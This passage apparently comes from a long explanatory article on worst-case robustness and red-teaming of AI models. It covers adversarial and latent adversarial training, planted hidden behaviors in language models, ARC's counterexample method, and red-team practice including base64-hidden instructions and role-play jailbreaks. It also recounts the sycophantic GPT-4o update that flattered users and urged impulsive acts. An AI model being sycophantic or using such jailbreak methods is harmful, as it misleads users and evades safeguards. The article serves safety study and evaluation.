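The radius in these methods allows for change in general, without listing particular changes. Jo and colleagues use a formula that bases the radius on the number of examples in each group. This is sensible protection against small samples, but it gives large groups the smallest radius even though they can change too.

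The inner level might also cover a cue that nobody named, if changing the cue moves an image only a short distance in the network's internal representation. But if the network has learned to rely on the object beside the car, replacing a fire hydrant with a cow probably moves the image a long way.

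## 2018 onward: alignment researchers try to cover failures nobody has listed

Group labels and radii protect a model against changes that somebody could describe, or that are small in the numbers the network processes. Some alignment researchers wanted to train systems that never fail catastrophically on any input, because they expected future AI systems to take actions where a single mistake could do irreversible harm. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described the problem in early 2018. He thought its difficulty was one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with ordinary machine learning might prove impossible.

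### Bad luck and deliberate search

Testing can't rule out rare failures in a heavily used system. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) shows this with a simple model. A system fails with the same unknown probability on every request, and before testing, every value of that probability is equally likely. If the system then handles *n* test requests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next *m* requests is

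*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After a million clean tests, the chance of a failure is about 1 percent over the next 10,000 requests and 99 percent over the next 100 million.

Even this assumes that requests after deployment resemble those in the tests. An attacker will choose requests that don't, and a capable AI system with goals of its own might look for situations that its developers never tested.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, argued in 2021 that people often confuse this kind of search with bad luck. If a system has 100 weak points, fixing 99 of them removes 99 percent of the risk from random events. But the fixes achieve little against something that is searching for a weak point, because it will probably find the one that remains.

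Shlegeris thought both situations arise in AI. A misaligned system would search for gaps, so blocking only some of its strategies isn't much progress. The training process, however, isn't aimed at producing a harmful model. The risk there depends on how common harmful models are among those that training might produce, which a developer can reason about with ordinary probabilities.

Researchers can also assume the worst for convenience. Although an eavesdropper rarely reads every message, cryptographers assume that one does, because a method that works in that case also works in every milder one.

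Christiano limited the problem to preventing "malign" failures, where the system stays competent but works toward a goal that nobody intended. He didn't think it necessary, or even possible, to prevent a system from ever performing badly in new situations. Hubinger's version of this standard allows a system to make honest mistakes or do nothing useful. That makes a guarantee over all inputs look less hopeless, but somebody has to decide which failures are malign, and Christiano conceded that the line isn't always clear.

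### Can anything hold for every input?

A researcher who wrote a doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions objected to Shlegeris that a fully worst-case problem in machine learning usually has no solution. The objection rests on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every learning algorithm does equally well on average over all possible tasks (AISafety.info, *What are the no free lunch theorems*).

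Suppose a program has to guess the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s. Whatever it guesses, some string continues with the other digit, so in the worst case every such program is wrong every time. The worst case therefore can't rank these programs, just as it couldn't rank the chatbot policies once the table included a medical emergency. A designer can take the worst case over one part of the environment, such as the wording of a request, and make statistical assumptions about the rest. But there are many parts to choose from, and the theorems don't determine which one to use.

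Another participant replied that good predictions are impossible in the worst case but low *regret* is a sensible goal. Suppose the program hears from *N* advisers before each of *T* guesses and gives more weight to those who have been right. A standard result says that, with suitable weights, its expected number of errors exceeds the best adviser's by at most

√( *T* × ln *N* / 2 )

With 100 advisers and 10,000 guesses, the bound is about 152 extra errors for every possible string. One contributor to the blog discussion *guarantee is another word for assumption* (2019) points out that such guarantees hold even if an adversary searches for the worst string.

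This reply works well for forecasting, but the designer still picks the advisers, and if all 100 predict badly, the program may too. A guarantee of at most 152 extra errors also helps little when one error could be catastrophic. The participant who defended low regret hoped that getting a robot not to kill anyone deliberately was a similarly reasonable goal, and added that it remained to be seen whether this was feasible.

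### The injury classifier

Redwood Research tried to reach this standard on a small problem, in a project Christiano had proposed. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler describes the aim as a system that never fails in the chosen way, "no matter what inputs it's given". The researcher who raised the no-free-lunch objection expected that the techniques of the time could not achieve full robustness, but thought people would learn something from the attempt.

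*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used fictional injuries as a stand-in for catastrophe. A language model added a sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and a classifier rejected any continuation that seemed to introduce an injury. Attackers could write any text, however much it differed from an original.

1. The team trained a first classifier on about 166,000 passages that paid contractors had labelled.
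2. Contractors wrote passages that described injuries but got past the classifier.
3. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased those passages to produce thousands more.
4. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

People labelled the new passages after each kind of attack, and the team retrained the classifier on them.

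After this training, the average time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool and from 13 to 26 minutes with it. The 44-minute estimate is rough, with a 95 percent interval from 31 to 67. On ordinary stories, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training. It also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, though raters found that this hardly affected the quality of the resulting stories.

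In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research is much more downbeat and regrets the tone of its first announcement. Adversarial training hadn't lowered the failure rate on randomly drawn passages or eliminated blatant failures. After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes constructing a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10 percent probability of being injurious, low enough to pass.

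The rules allowed any text, so the uncertainty set was formally as large as possible, but the contractors' instructions determined which part of it the classifier trained on. Redwood had told them to lower the classifier's score as far as possible while keeping the passage injurious, and the easiest way to do that was to write borderline cases. In one, a remark merely implies that someone's throat was slit the day before. As a result, the classifier trained on few blatant injuries of the kind it later missed.

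Redwood Research also suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of these particular attacks. Doubling the time needed for an attack is an improvement against those attackers, but it is weak evidence of improvement against others.

The result also doesn't prove that adversarial training can't work, because the classifier was small and had barely learned from the attacks. At an ordinary cutoff of 50 percent, it let through more than 99 percent of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites, although people had labelled about two-thirds of them as describing an injury. Redwood moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check. It also recommended studying failures that only a competent model could produce, because a weak classifier can miss an injury by misunderstanding the story.

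Attackers can also fail to find a bad input that exists. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues planted hidden behaviors in language models, then applied adversarial training without the trigger for those behaviors. The training could leave the behavior in place, and *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) reports that in one instance it entrenched the behavior.

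### Describing an input without producing it

Christiano had anticipated this weakness. However long an adversary searches, it may miss failures that turn up in use, and some inputs, such as next year's news, can't be produced during training at all. He proposed letting the adversary describe a situation instead of producing it, and Hubinger developed the idea as relaxed adversarial training.

1. An AI system acting as the adversary examines the model and proposes a description, such as "a message reporting that a war has begun".
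2. An overseer, which is an AI system working with human help, estimates how often requests in use will fit the description. It also estimates how likely the model is to behave unacceptably when they do.
3. Training penalizes the model by the product of those two estimates.
4. The adversary looks for a new description that fits the updated model's weaknesses.

The product approximates the probability of unacceptable behavior in use:

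P(request fits) × P(unacceptable behavior, given that it fits)

If one request in 100,000 fits the description and the model would misbehave on half of those, the estimate is one failure in 200,000 requests. Nobody has to write such a request to make this estimate, but the overseer must infer the model's behavior from its internals, which requires better tools for understanding neural networks than anyone had in 2019. In Hubinger's version, the overseer is built from the model, so developers must also stop a misaligned model from corrupting its own oversight.

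The uncertainty set now depends on what the adversary may describe. Christiano would allow "an input that contains X" but not "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because the second description includes the failure itself, so even a good model could not pass. He wanted a language in which a good model can behave acceptably on every permitted description, and in which an adversary can easily find a description on which a model fails, if there is one. These aims conflict because each addition to the language gives the adversary more descriptions to choose from, and a good model must behave acceptably on all of them.

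Hubinger suggested allowing almost any description and having the overseer discount absurd ones by estimating how often each will apply. This avoids a strict cutoff, but the overseer then needs a good forecast of what the system will encounter in use. People turn to worst-case methods in large part because they lack such a forecast.

Redwood listed simple forms of relaxed adversarial training among the things to try after the injury project. The idea has had more influence through a variant that Christiano also mentioned, in which the adversary directly controls part of the model's internal computation.

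### Disturbing the model from inside

Casper and colleagues tested that variant, *latent adversarial training*. They split a network into a first part *f*, which turns an input *x* into a long list of internal numbers called activations, and a second part *g*, which turns the activations into an answer. The objective is

min over θ of [ sum over examples of ( max over δ of *L*( *g*( *f*(*x*) + δ ), *y* ) ) ], with the norm of δ at most ε

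Here ε is the radius. The other symbols, the search and the update are the same as in norm-bounded training on images, but the computer alters the activations instead of the pixels or words.

Later layers of a network represent more abstract features than its inputs do, so a modest internal change may trigger a behavior that otherwise requires a rare input. Training against the internal change might then remove the behavior even if nobody finds the input. The method doesn't assume an attacker who can change the model's internals.

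In tests on photographs, the models faced 18 kinds of attack that were absent from training. Latent training produced the best trade-offs between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack, and its overall improvement was 68 percent larger than that from ordinary adversarial training. Most models given ordinary norm-bounded training became less robust to these attacks. For a text classifier trained on data from Redwood's injury project, the advantage of latent training was only about 1 percent.

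Casper and colleagues planted the same hidden behaviors in Llama-2-7B, a chatbot model from Meta, in two experiments with different training texts. Latent training removed the behaviors better in one experiment, and ordinary adversarial training did so in the other. In some settings, both methods entrenched the behaviors, as did training with random disturbances.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the choice of layer and that it is hard to "select [the perturbation size] in a principled way". A radius of 8 on an image corresponds to a change that people can look at, but the same number applied to activations does not. A set of internal perturbations also includes some that no real input could cause. The researchers tried several layers and kept one that gave good accuracy on both clean and attacked data, but a developer worried about failures nobody has listed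 can measure only the failures already known.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes later versions of this method, which aim the disturbance at particular harmful behaviors. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that this makes the training too narrow. If the search always pushes the model toward one fixed harmful reply, the model learns to resist that kind of reply, but real jailbreaks may get it to play a role, write code or switch languages.

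The method searches for several disturbances at once. It injects each into an early layer and measures the average shift this causes in a deeper layer across a batch of harmful requests. The search maximizes the *nuclear norm* of those shifts, which is larger when the shifts are big and point in different directions. Two shifts of length 1 score about 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. The developer then trains the model to refuse the harmful requests under every disturbance the search found, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the originals.

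In tests on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, Chen and colleagues report better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals. The developer no longer has to supply a harmful reply as a target, but still has to choose two layers and the number and strength of the disturbances. The method also starts from requests that someone has already recognised as harmful.

### Choosing levels from a family

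For AI agents that act in simulated worlds, such as mazes, developers can search over whole environments. In 2020 Michael Dennis and colleagues proposed a method based on minimax regret:

1. A program called the designer picks a level from a family of possible levels.
2. Two agents attempt the level, and the second agent's lead over the first serves as an estimate of the first agent's regret.
3. Training rewards the first agent for closing the gap, and rewards the designer and the second agent for widening it.

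If the designer were rewarded for making the first agent's score as low as possible, it could build mazes with no way through. Rewarding it for regret removes that incentive, because no agent can score on such mazes and so their regret is zero.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies this criterion to agents that remain competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal, much like the malign failures that worried Christiano. An invented example shows why this might help. An agent should collect a coin that lies in the top right corner in 9,999 of every 10,000 levels. An agent that always runs to that corner collects an average of 0.9999 coins per level, while one that looks for the coin collects 1, so training on average score barely favors the second agent. But the corner-seeker's largest regret is 1 and the coin-seeker's is 0, so a designer looking for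 regret will keep producing the rare levels until the agent learns to look for the coin.

The estimate of regret can be wrong. If both agents run to the corner, their scores don't differ and the designer learns nothing. *No Regrets* (2024) investigates such estimates and tries to improve them. Some regret is impossible to remove, as when an agent must choose between two doors with no clue which one hides the coin. The designer can keep choosing such levels while the agent stops improving elsewhere, much as a mistaken case dominated the chatbot company's table. Michael Beukman and colleagues proposed a refinement in 2024 to deal with this.

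The method doesn't help if the family has no levels with the coin outside the corner, because the corner-seeker's largest regret is then 0 and the method accepts it. Whoever writes the level generator decides what can vary. Writing one is manageable for a maze with a few walls and objects, but nobody has a generator for everything people might ask a chatbot to do.

### Proposals and counterexamples

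The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, moved the search for the worst case from training to research. One side proposes a training algorithm and the other looks for a counterexample. In Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021), the same researcher does both, proposing an algorithm and then trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces a system that deliberately deceives people and resists correction. One such story, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject the algorithm. Christiano estimated a 25 to 50 percent chance of eventually finding an algorithm that passes this test.

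Thinking up a story takes much less time than building and testing a system, and can reveal problems that arise only in systems nobody can build yet.

How good the result is depends on what counts as plausible. One proposal was to search for a model of the world that people can understand and that also predicts the AI's data well. Christiano imagined an AI that simulates everything atom by atom and takes its predictions directly from the simulation. An explanation of what the atoms mean in human terms would complicate that model without improving any prediction, so the search would never favour a model that included one.

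Christiano then noticed that this story contradicts itself, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and can't simulate itself in full detail. That saved the proposal only briefly, since an AI could cause the same difficulty by using concepts that were simpler than human ones and just as alien. Christiano thought this revised story could actually happen, so the proposal still needed repair.

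Here the uncertainty set is the collection of stories that a few researchers find believable. Christiano admits that the problem is "incredibly imprecise", since it depends on what makes a story plausible and what can be assumed when designing an algorithm. If every algorithm seems bound to fail, he may add an assumption about the world that would make alignment possible and exclude the stories that violate it. Gorissen and colleagues recommend something similar to engineers whose solutions turn out too conservative. This is a reasonable way to do research as long as researchers keep stating the added assumption, because any guarantee will depend on it.

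In 2025, ARC reoriented its work around a more concrete goal, described in its *Competing with sampling*: predicting a neural network's outputs better than random sampling can. Sampling is impractical for very rare failures. If a model fails on one request in a billion, a tester needs about 3 billion random requests for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. ARC wants to calculate the probability of such failures from the network's structure. It conjectures that a method of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the "matching sampling principle."

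*Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's earlier experiments, reports that methods that look inside a model beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. The team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights, which are very different from the models behind chatbots.

Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* lists the agenda's target as the worst case, but describes its current goal as predicting a network's outputs for a *given* distribution of inputs. If that distribution leaves out misuse split into harmless-looking pieces, even a perfect calculation of the outputs will miss it.

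*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises another difficulty. An explanation of a network has limited room, and a model's covert pursuit of its own aims may contribute nothing to its performance in training. ARC needs a method that reliably explains such behavior without using that room for countless other details that don't affect performance. Someone back at ARC in 2026 claims in a comment to have much clearer answers to most of the criticisms than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

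The agenda still has some support. Shallow Review estimates that 1 to 10 full-time staff work on it. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's returning executive director calls the agenda an ambitious bet and expects the organization to grow rapidly.

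## 2022 onward: deciding what red teams look for

No company can yet calculate how often a model will fail in use, so companies ask people to make it fail before release. OpenAI has brought in outside experts to do this since 2022, when it launched its image generator DALL-E 2. The uncertainty set is the scope of their testing. Testers could try almost anything, but they mostly try what somebody has asked them to, as Redwood's contractors did when they wrote about borderline injuries.

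### How an exercise gets its scope

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe how the company sets up an exercise:

1. Staff decide which kinds of harm to test first and what threat model the testers should assume.
2. They recruit people to suit those priorities. For GPT-4 they gave priority to natural science, hacking and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3 they cared more about misleading pictures and bias.
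3. They choose which version of the model the testers get. An early version without safeguards shows how much harm the model could do, but the results may be out of date by launch. Testing the finished product avoids that problem, but by then the public is using it too.
4. They write instructions and pick an interface. A chat window like the public one encourages testers to explore, while a form with preset tasks gives tidier data.
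5. Testers record each finding, usually in a fixed format and often with a level of risk. Staff then decide whether it breaks one of the company's policies.

Sometimes no policy applies to what a red team finds, and staff must decide whether to write one or change how they want the model to behave. So although an outside tester can report a harm that nobody had listed, the company decides whether to treat it as one.

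Time limits matter too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and testing methods, some of which gave testers half an hour and others two weeks.

### The case for expert priorities

OpenAI's staff generally set the first priorities for red teaming, because they have seen the early test results and know which new abilities to expect. Outside experts can then narrow these priorities or add to them.

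*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains Microsoft's similar approach in more detail. The company's red team starts with a possible real-world harm and works backwards to how someone might cause it. It considers what the system can do and where people will use it. Large models can often read base64, a text encoding, so an attacker can hide harmful instructions in it. Testing a small model for this attack would probably waste time if the model can't read base64. A given model is also more dangerous when it summarises patient records than when it helps with fiction.

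There is a good case for letting experts choose what to test, since testers' hours are scarce and most conceivable attacks aren't worth trying. Experts are also needed to recognise some failures. Microsoft's red team found that language models can reliably spot hate speech in another model's replies but are much less reliable at judging replies about medicine or weapons.

The team also poses as ordinary users who mean no harm. In one exercise, testers played people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary and a boss without specifying their genders, repeated each prompt 50 times and counted the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues complain that most safety research assumes an attacker and overlooks systems that fail by accident.

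Experts can only prioritize harms they think of, and their jobs influence which ones those are. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of people who do red teaming, policy teams tend to focus on regulation or the company's reputation. Harms that people know from their own lives, such as misgendering or coded hate speech, rarely become a formal part of the tests.

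Giving outside experts some freedom in what they test can uncover new risks. People testing GPT-4o's voice feature for OpenAI found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. Ahmad and colleagues list this as a newly discovered risk, and OpenAI later built safeguards and tests for it.

### Changing only the instructions

People carried out 38 of the 228 exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, and the rest were automated. The researchers identified thirteen ways the instructions differed. Some concern content, such as how narrowly the instructions describe the harm and whether they define it or give examples. Others concern the setting, such as the testers' expertise, the time allowed and the pay. In 2022 Anthropic told its testers to "make the AI behave badly", while other organizers handed out detailed lists of forbidden behavior. Human testers often receive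 rules about what they mustn't do, while automated testers, which are AI models themselves, are often told that no ethical limits apply to them.

To find out how much this matters, Feffer and colleagues varied the instructions and kept the attacker and its method the same:

1. They took instructions from five real exercises, run by organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute.
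2. A language model rewrote each one for three areas of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For physical harm, the broad version named only "physical harm", the intermediate one named loss of life, and the specific one added instructions for making the poison ricin.
3. The same model wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them with a standard automatic method.
4. The attacks went to five freely downloadable models, for 22,500 attempts in all. Another AI model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

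After the researchers discarded faulty responses, 20,812 attempts remained. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

| Description of the harm | Loss of autonomy | Physical harm | Psychological harm | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 19.2 | 14.6 | 20.7 | 18.3 |
| Intermediate | 18.9 | 13.1 | 16.0 | 16.1 |
| Specific | 15.3 | 12.5 | 22.7 | 17.3 |

Overall, attacks succeeded more often with broad or specific descriptions than with intermediate ones. The rise from intermediate to specific came entirely from psychological harm. In the other two areas, success fell with each step towards more detail. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9 percent of the time with a broad description but about 5 percent with a narrower one. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a notorious danger such as ricin makes the model refuse, while vaguer attacks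 get through.

The experiment can't fully separate the level of detail from the choice of harm. "Loss of autonomy" narrows first to copyright violations and then to copying a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. The pattern might have been different with another novel or another kind of lost autonomy.

Instructions with worked examples had a success rate of 21.7 percent, compared with 14.4 percent for those without. Instructions that defined the harm had a lower success rate than those that didn't (15.1 versus 18.7 percent). Short and long instructions (18.0 and 19.2 percent) both had higher success rates than medium ones (14.9 percent).

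The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than these figures suggest, because both depend on which of the five original texts a version came from. The texts also differ in other ways, and thousands of attacks can't make up for having only five texts. When a stronger model wrote the instructions and attacks, neither effect was statistically significant on the main test once the analysis allowed for other differences between the texts. Both were highly significant without that allowance, but those other differences might explain the result.

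Feffer and colleagues also conclude that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model. A typical change in the area of harm multiplies the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by 1.31. These changes would raise a success rate of 17 percent to about 20 and 21 percent, respectively.

That holds for the five models in the main experiment, which were about equally easy to attack. When the researchers added a leading commercial model with much stronger defences, the effects of the instructions stayed in the same directions, but a typical change of model now multiplied the odds by about 5.7. Someone comparing a well-defended model with a poorly defended one would probably see the difference under any of the 45 versions.

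A success rate also doesn't measure the range of harms found. An exercise that succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, always by getting the model to copy a novel, has twice the success rate of one that succeeds in 10 of 100 but finds 10 different harms. Feffer and colleagues treat the rate only as a rough guide to where an approach draws out harm.

Some of the attacks hardly touched the harm in question. From one set of instructions about loss of autonomy, the attacking model produced a request to explain climate change. From another, about copyright, it produced a request for the first page of the US Constitution, which anyone may copy. (Both were first drafts, before refinement.)

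The instructions did change what the attacks were about. For self-harm, one version led to an attack in which the model plays a forum moderator searching for troubled users, and another led to an attack in which it plays a therapist with a distressed client. A red team may therefore find few failures in an area because its instructions were unhelpful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low. Feffer and colleagues want organisers to publish their instructions, or at least describe them along the thirteen dimensions, so that readers can judge how much evidence of safety a low attack success rate provides.

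### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Changes in wording moved these results by a few percentage points. Leaving a harm out of the tests can matter far more, and OpenAI has been unusually frank about one such case.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

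OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes in training, including one that rewarded the model for replies that users had given a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked how its models answered questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Other tests covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and their results generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

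OpenAI had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its published rules for its models discouraged it. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. Some expert testers said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't flag sycophancy as such. OpenAI weighed their impression against good test results and a successful user trial, and chose to launch.

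By Sunday, April 27, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The user trial could hardly have caught this failure, because people tend to like a model that flatters them. Red teaming might not have caught it either. OpenAI used red teams for its most advanced models and for risky new products, so it might not have used one for a routine update. Five months earlier, Ahmad and colleagues had published a sample list of areas for red teams to explore. The list doesn't mention sycophancy, though it includes a closely related topic, whether a model is more willing to form emotional attachments or give personal advice.

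In May, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also said that problems with a model's behavior could now block a launch even if the user trial went well, and that some updates would go to volunteers first.

In October, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety testing. More than 170 clinicians had helped with the work, for instance by writing model answers and rating replies. OpenAI then compared two versions of its next main model, GPT-5, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The table gives the percentage of replies that met its standard.

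| Area | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50 | 97 |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27 | 92 |

OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the scores don't measure how often either version failed in ordinary use. But the August figures do show how many failures can go unnoticed without a test for them. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI had said that GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o at avoiding sycophancy and unhealthy reliance. That may well be true, but once there was a test for reliance, the model fell short in half of the difficult conversations.

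OpenAI estimates that about 0.15 percent of users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 500 million users, that would be 750,000 people, but a trial with a few thousand users would include only a handful.

Clinicians also helped decide what counted as a bad reply, and they agreed with each other between 71 and 77 percent of the time. Even after a harm is on the list, someone still has to decide which replies count as examples of it.

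### Testers from the groups at risk

If developers overlook harms they don't experience, they could recruit people who do. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested this idea at Google in *STAR*. Their 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a commercial model. For each conversation, a program wrote instructions by randomly combining settings, such as which rule the tester should get the model to break, how aggressive to be and which group the model should insult. When the target was a demographic group, members of that group attacked the model in half of the conversations and other people did in the rest.

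The two kinds of attacker did about equally well, but matching made a difference when people judged the results. For hate speech, raters who belonged to the targeted group thought the model had broken the rule in 50 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for other raters. For stereotypes, the figures were 44 and 41 percent, a gap that chance could explain. The size of the overall gap is uncertain because Weidinger and colleagues report it as 45 against 30 percent in their text and 45 against 39 percent in a table.

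Members of the group more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Other raters seemed more likely to object when the model let a user's offensive remark pass. Each side noticed things the other missed, which is a reason to include both. When two raters disagreed strongly, a third read their reasons and gave a separate judgement.

Because the researchers had given testers detailed instructions to target combinations of race and gender, they also found that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. They found no significant difference when they compared races or genders separately. The bias of the lender who rejected every younger woman was hard to detect for the same reason.

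The company had set the scope of this testing in advance. The rules came from its own content policy, and hate speech and stereotypes were already on the list. The experiment is good evidence that matched raters recognise more violations of a known rule, but it gives little reason to expect that they would have added a new one.

### Public exercises and real complaints

Another remedy is to open red teaming to the public and give participants fewer instructions. Weidinger and colleagues compared their own conversations with those from Anthropic's 2022 exercise, those from a public exercise at the hacker convention DEF CON, and a sample in which real users had flagged a model's behavior as undesirable. A computer sorted all the conversations into 20 themes. The table shows the percentage of each collection that fell under some of these themes.

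| Theme | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Images and software | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4 | 21.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Passwords and account security | 2.6 | 0.2 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| Personal and financial data | 0.8 | 3.2 | 12.7 | 0.2 |
| Gender and racial bias | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 25.5 |

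The DEF CON testers explored areas that the others had neglected. A quarter of their conversations were about passwords or private data, compared with less than 4 percent in the other two exercises. But open instructions didn't produce broad coverage. Testers at DEF CON and Anthropic concentrated on certain topics that the organisers hadn't singled out. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that testers tend to choose what they know or what is easy to exploit, especially if the organisers reward quick finds.

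None of the three exercises came close to matching what users complained about. Advice was the largest theme among the flagged conversations, but the testers barely covered it. Part of the gap exists because STAR's testers couldn't upload files and because users may flag replies that are useless but harmless. Still, a sycophantic model can do a lot of damage when it gives advice. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that it hadn't made people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a primary focus.

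In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) recommend combining red teaming with field tests, which would show how often failures occur in normal use. They also want people outside the company, especially those a system might hurt, to help decide what to test. OpenAI's plan to try some updates on volunteers is a modest step in this direction, but volunteers who enjoy flattery could mislead the company just as the users in its trial did.

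### Testing without an invitation

A company that invites outside testers still chooses them and sets their first priorities. Ahmad and colleagues point out that early access can give testers an advantage in their own research or business. People who test a model without an invitation can choose their own scope, but they may be breaking the company's terms of service.

Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, got no reply and did not test those models. They also could not test some freely downloadable models, because the licences forbid it. They had authorisation to use one commercial model family, but legal restrictions and the companies' failure to reply had otherwise narrowed their choice of targets before the experiment began.

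In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called on AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. Such a promise would have removed the obstacle that Feffer and colleagues met, but it wouldn't guarantee that independent testers found harms a developer had missed. The comparison with users' complaints suggests that testers would need to look at everyday use as well as attacks.

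### Automated testers

Automation lets red teams try far more attacks. Microsoft's red team built a free tool called PyRIT that rewrites prompts, runs known attacks and scores the replies. A model may give different answers to the same prompt, so PyRIT can also repeat an attack many times to estimate how often it works. A person still has to supply the goal, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the tool shouldn't replace people, who are better at setting priorities and defining new kinds of harm.

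Some automated methods learn what to look for from a collection of examples, or from a classifier that scores the model's replies, so nobody has to name a harm. The uncertainty set then depends on whoever chose the examples or trained the classifier. If nobody trained the classifier to count flattery as a possible harm, a testing agent could elicit many sycophantic replies and report none of them.

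Newer auditing agents, such as Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, can hold long conversations with a model and adapt to its answers. The agent may provoke failures in ways its users would never have thought of, but it starts from short written instructions about what to investigate. Sycophancy was among the behaviors Petri checked for when it was released, six months after the GPT-4o update.

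## 2024 onward: deciding whose preferences count as a group

Companies train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, such as the thumbs-up ratings that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Those people disagree about religion, politics and the best length for an answer, so one model can't please them all. In 2024 researchers began to apply worst-case methods to this problem. In these methods, the uncertainty set contains groups of people, or ranges of opinion close to those in the data.

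### How comparisons become a model

A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such comparisons, the developer fits a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score *r*. In the standard formula, named after Bradley and Terry, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

e^(*r*(A)) / ( e^(*r*(A)) + e^(*r*(B)) )

The developer then adjusts the chatbot to raise its average score minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as (the reference model). The penalty is a number β times the relative entropy between the two models' answers.

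This can turn a majority into near-unanimity. If 80 percent of people prefer A and 20 percent prefer B, the fitted scores for A and B differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the best-scoring chatbot gives A about a million times as often as B.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. For each comparison it calculates a margin *m*, which is β times the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. It then minimizes the average of

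log(1 + e^(−*m*))

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward model *r*ᵤ for each group *u* and choose the chatbot's policy π by

max over π of [ min over groups *u* of ( average of *r*ᵤ under π ) − β × relative entropy from the reference model ]

They prove that training on a single reward model leaves each distinctive group short of its ideal by at least a certain amount, which is larger for smaller groups and more unusual preferences. They call this an impossibility result. But their own method also produces one model for everybody, so it can't give each group its ideal either and only makes a different compromise.

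Developers often don't know who belongs to which group, so the method sorts people by their choices:

1. The developer decides how many groups there will be and starts with one reward model for each.
2. The computer assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
3. It refits each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeats from step 2 until the assignments settle.
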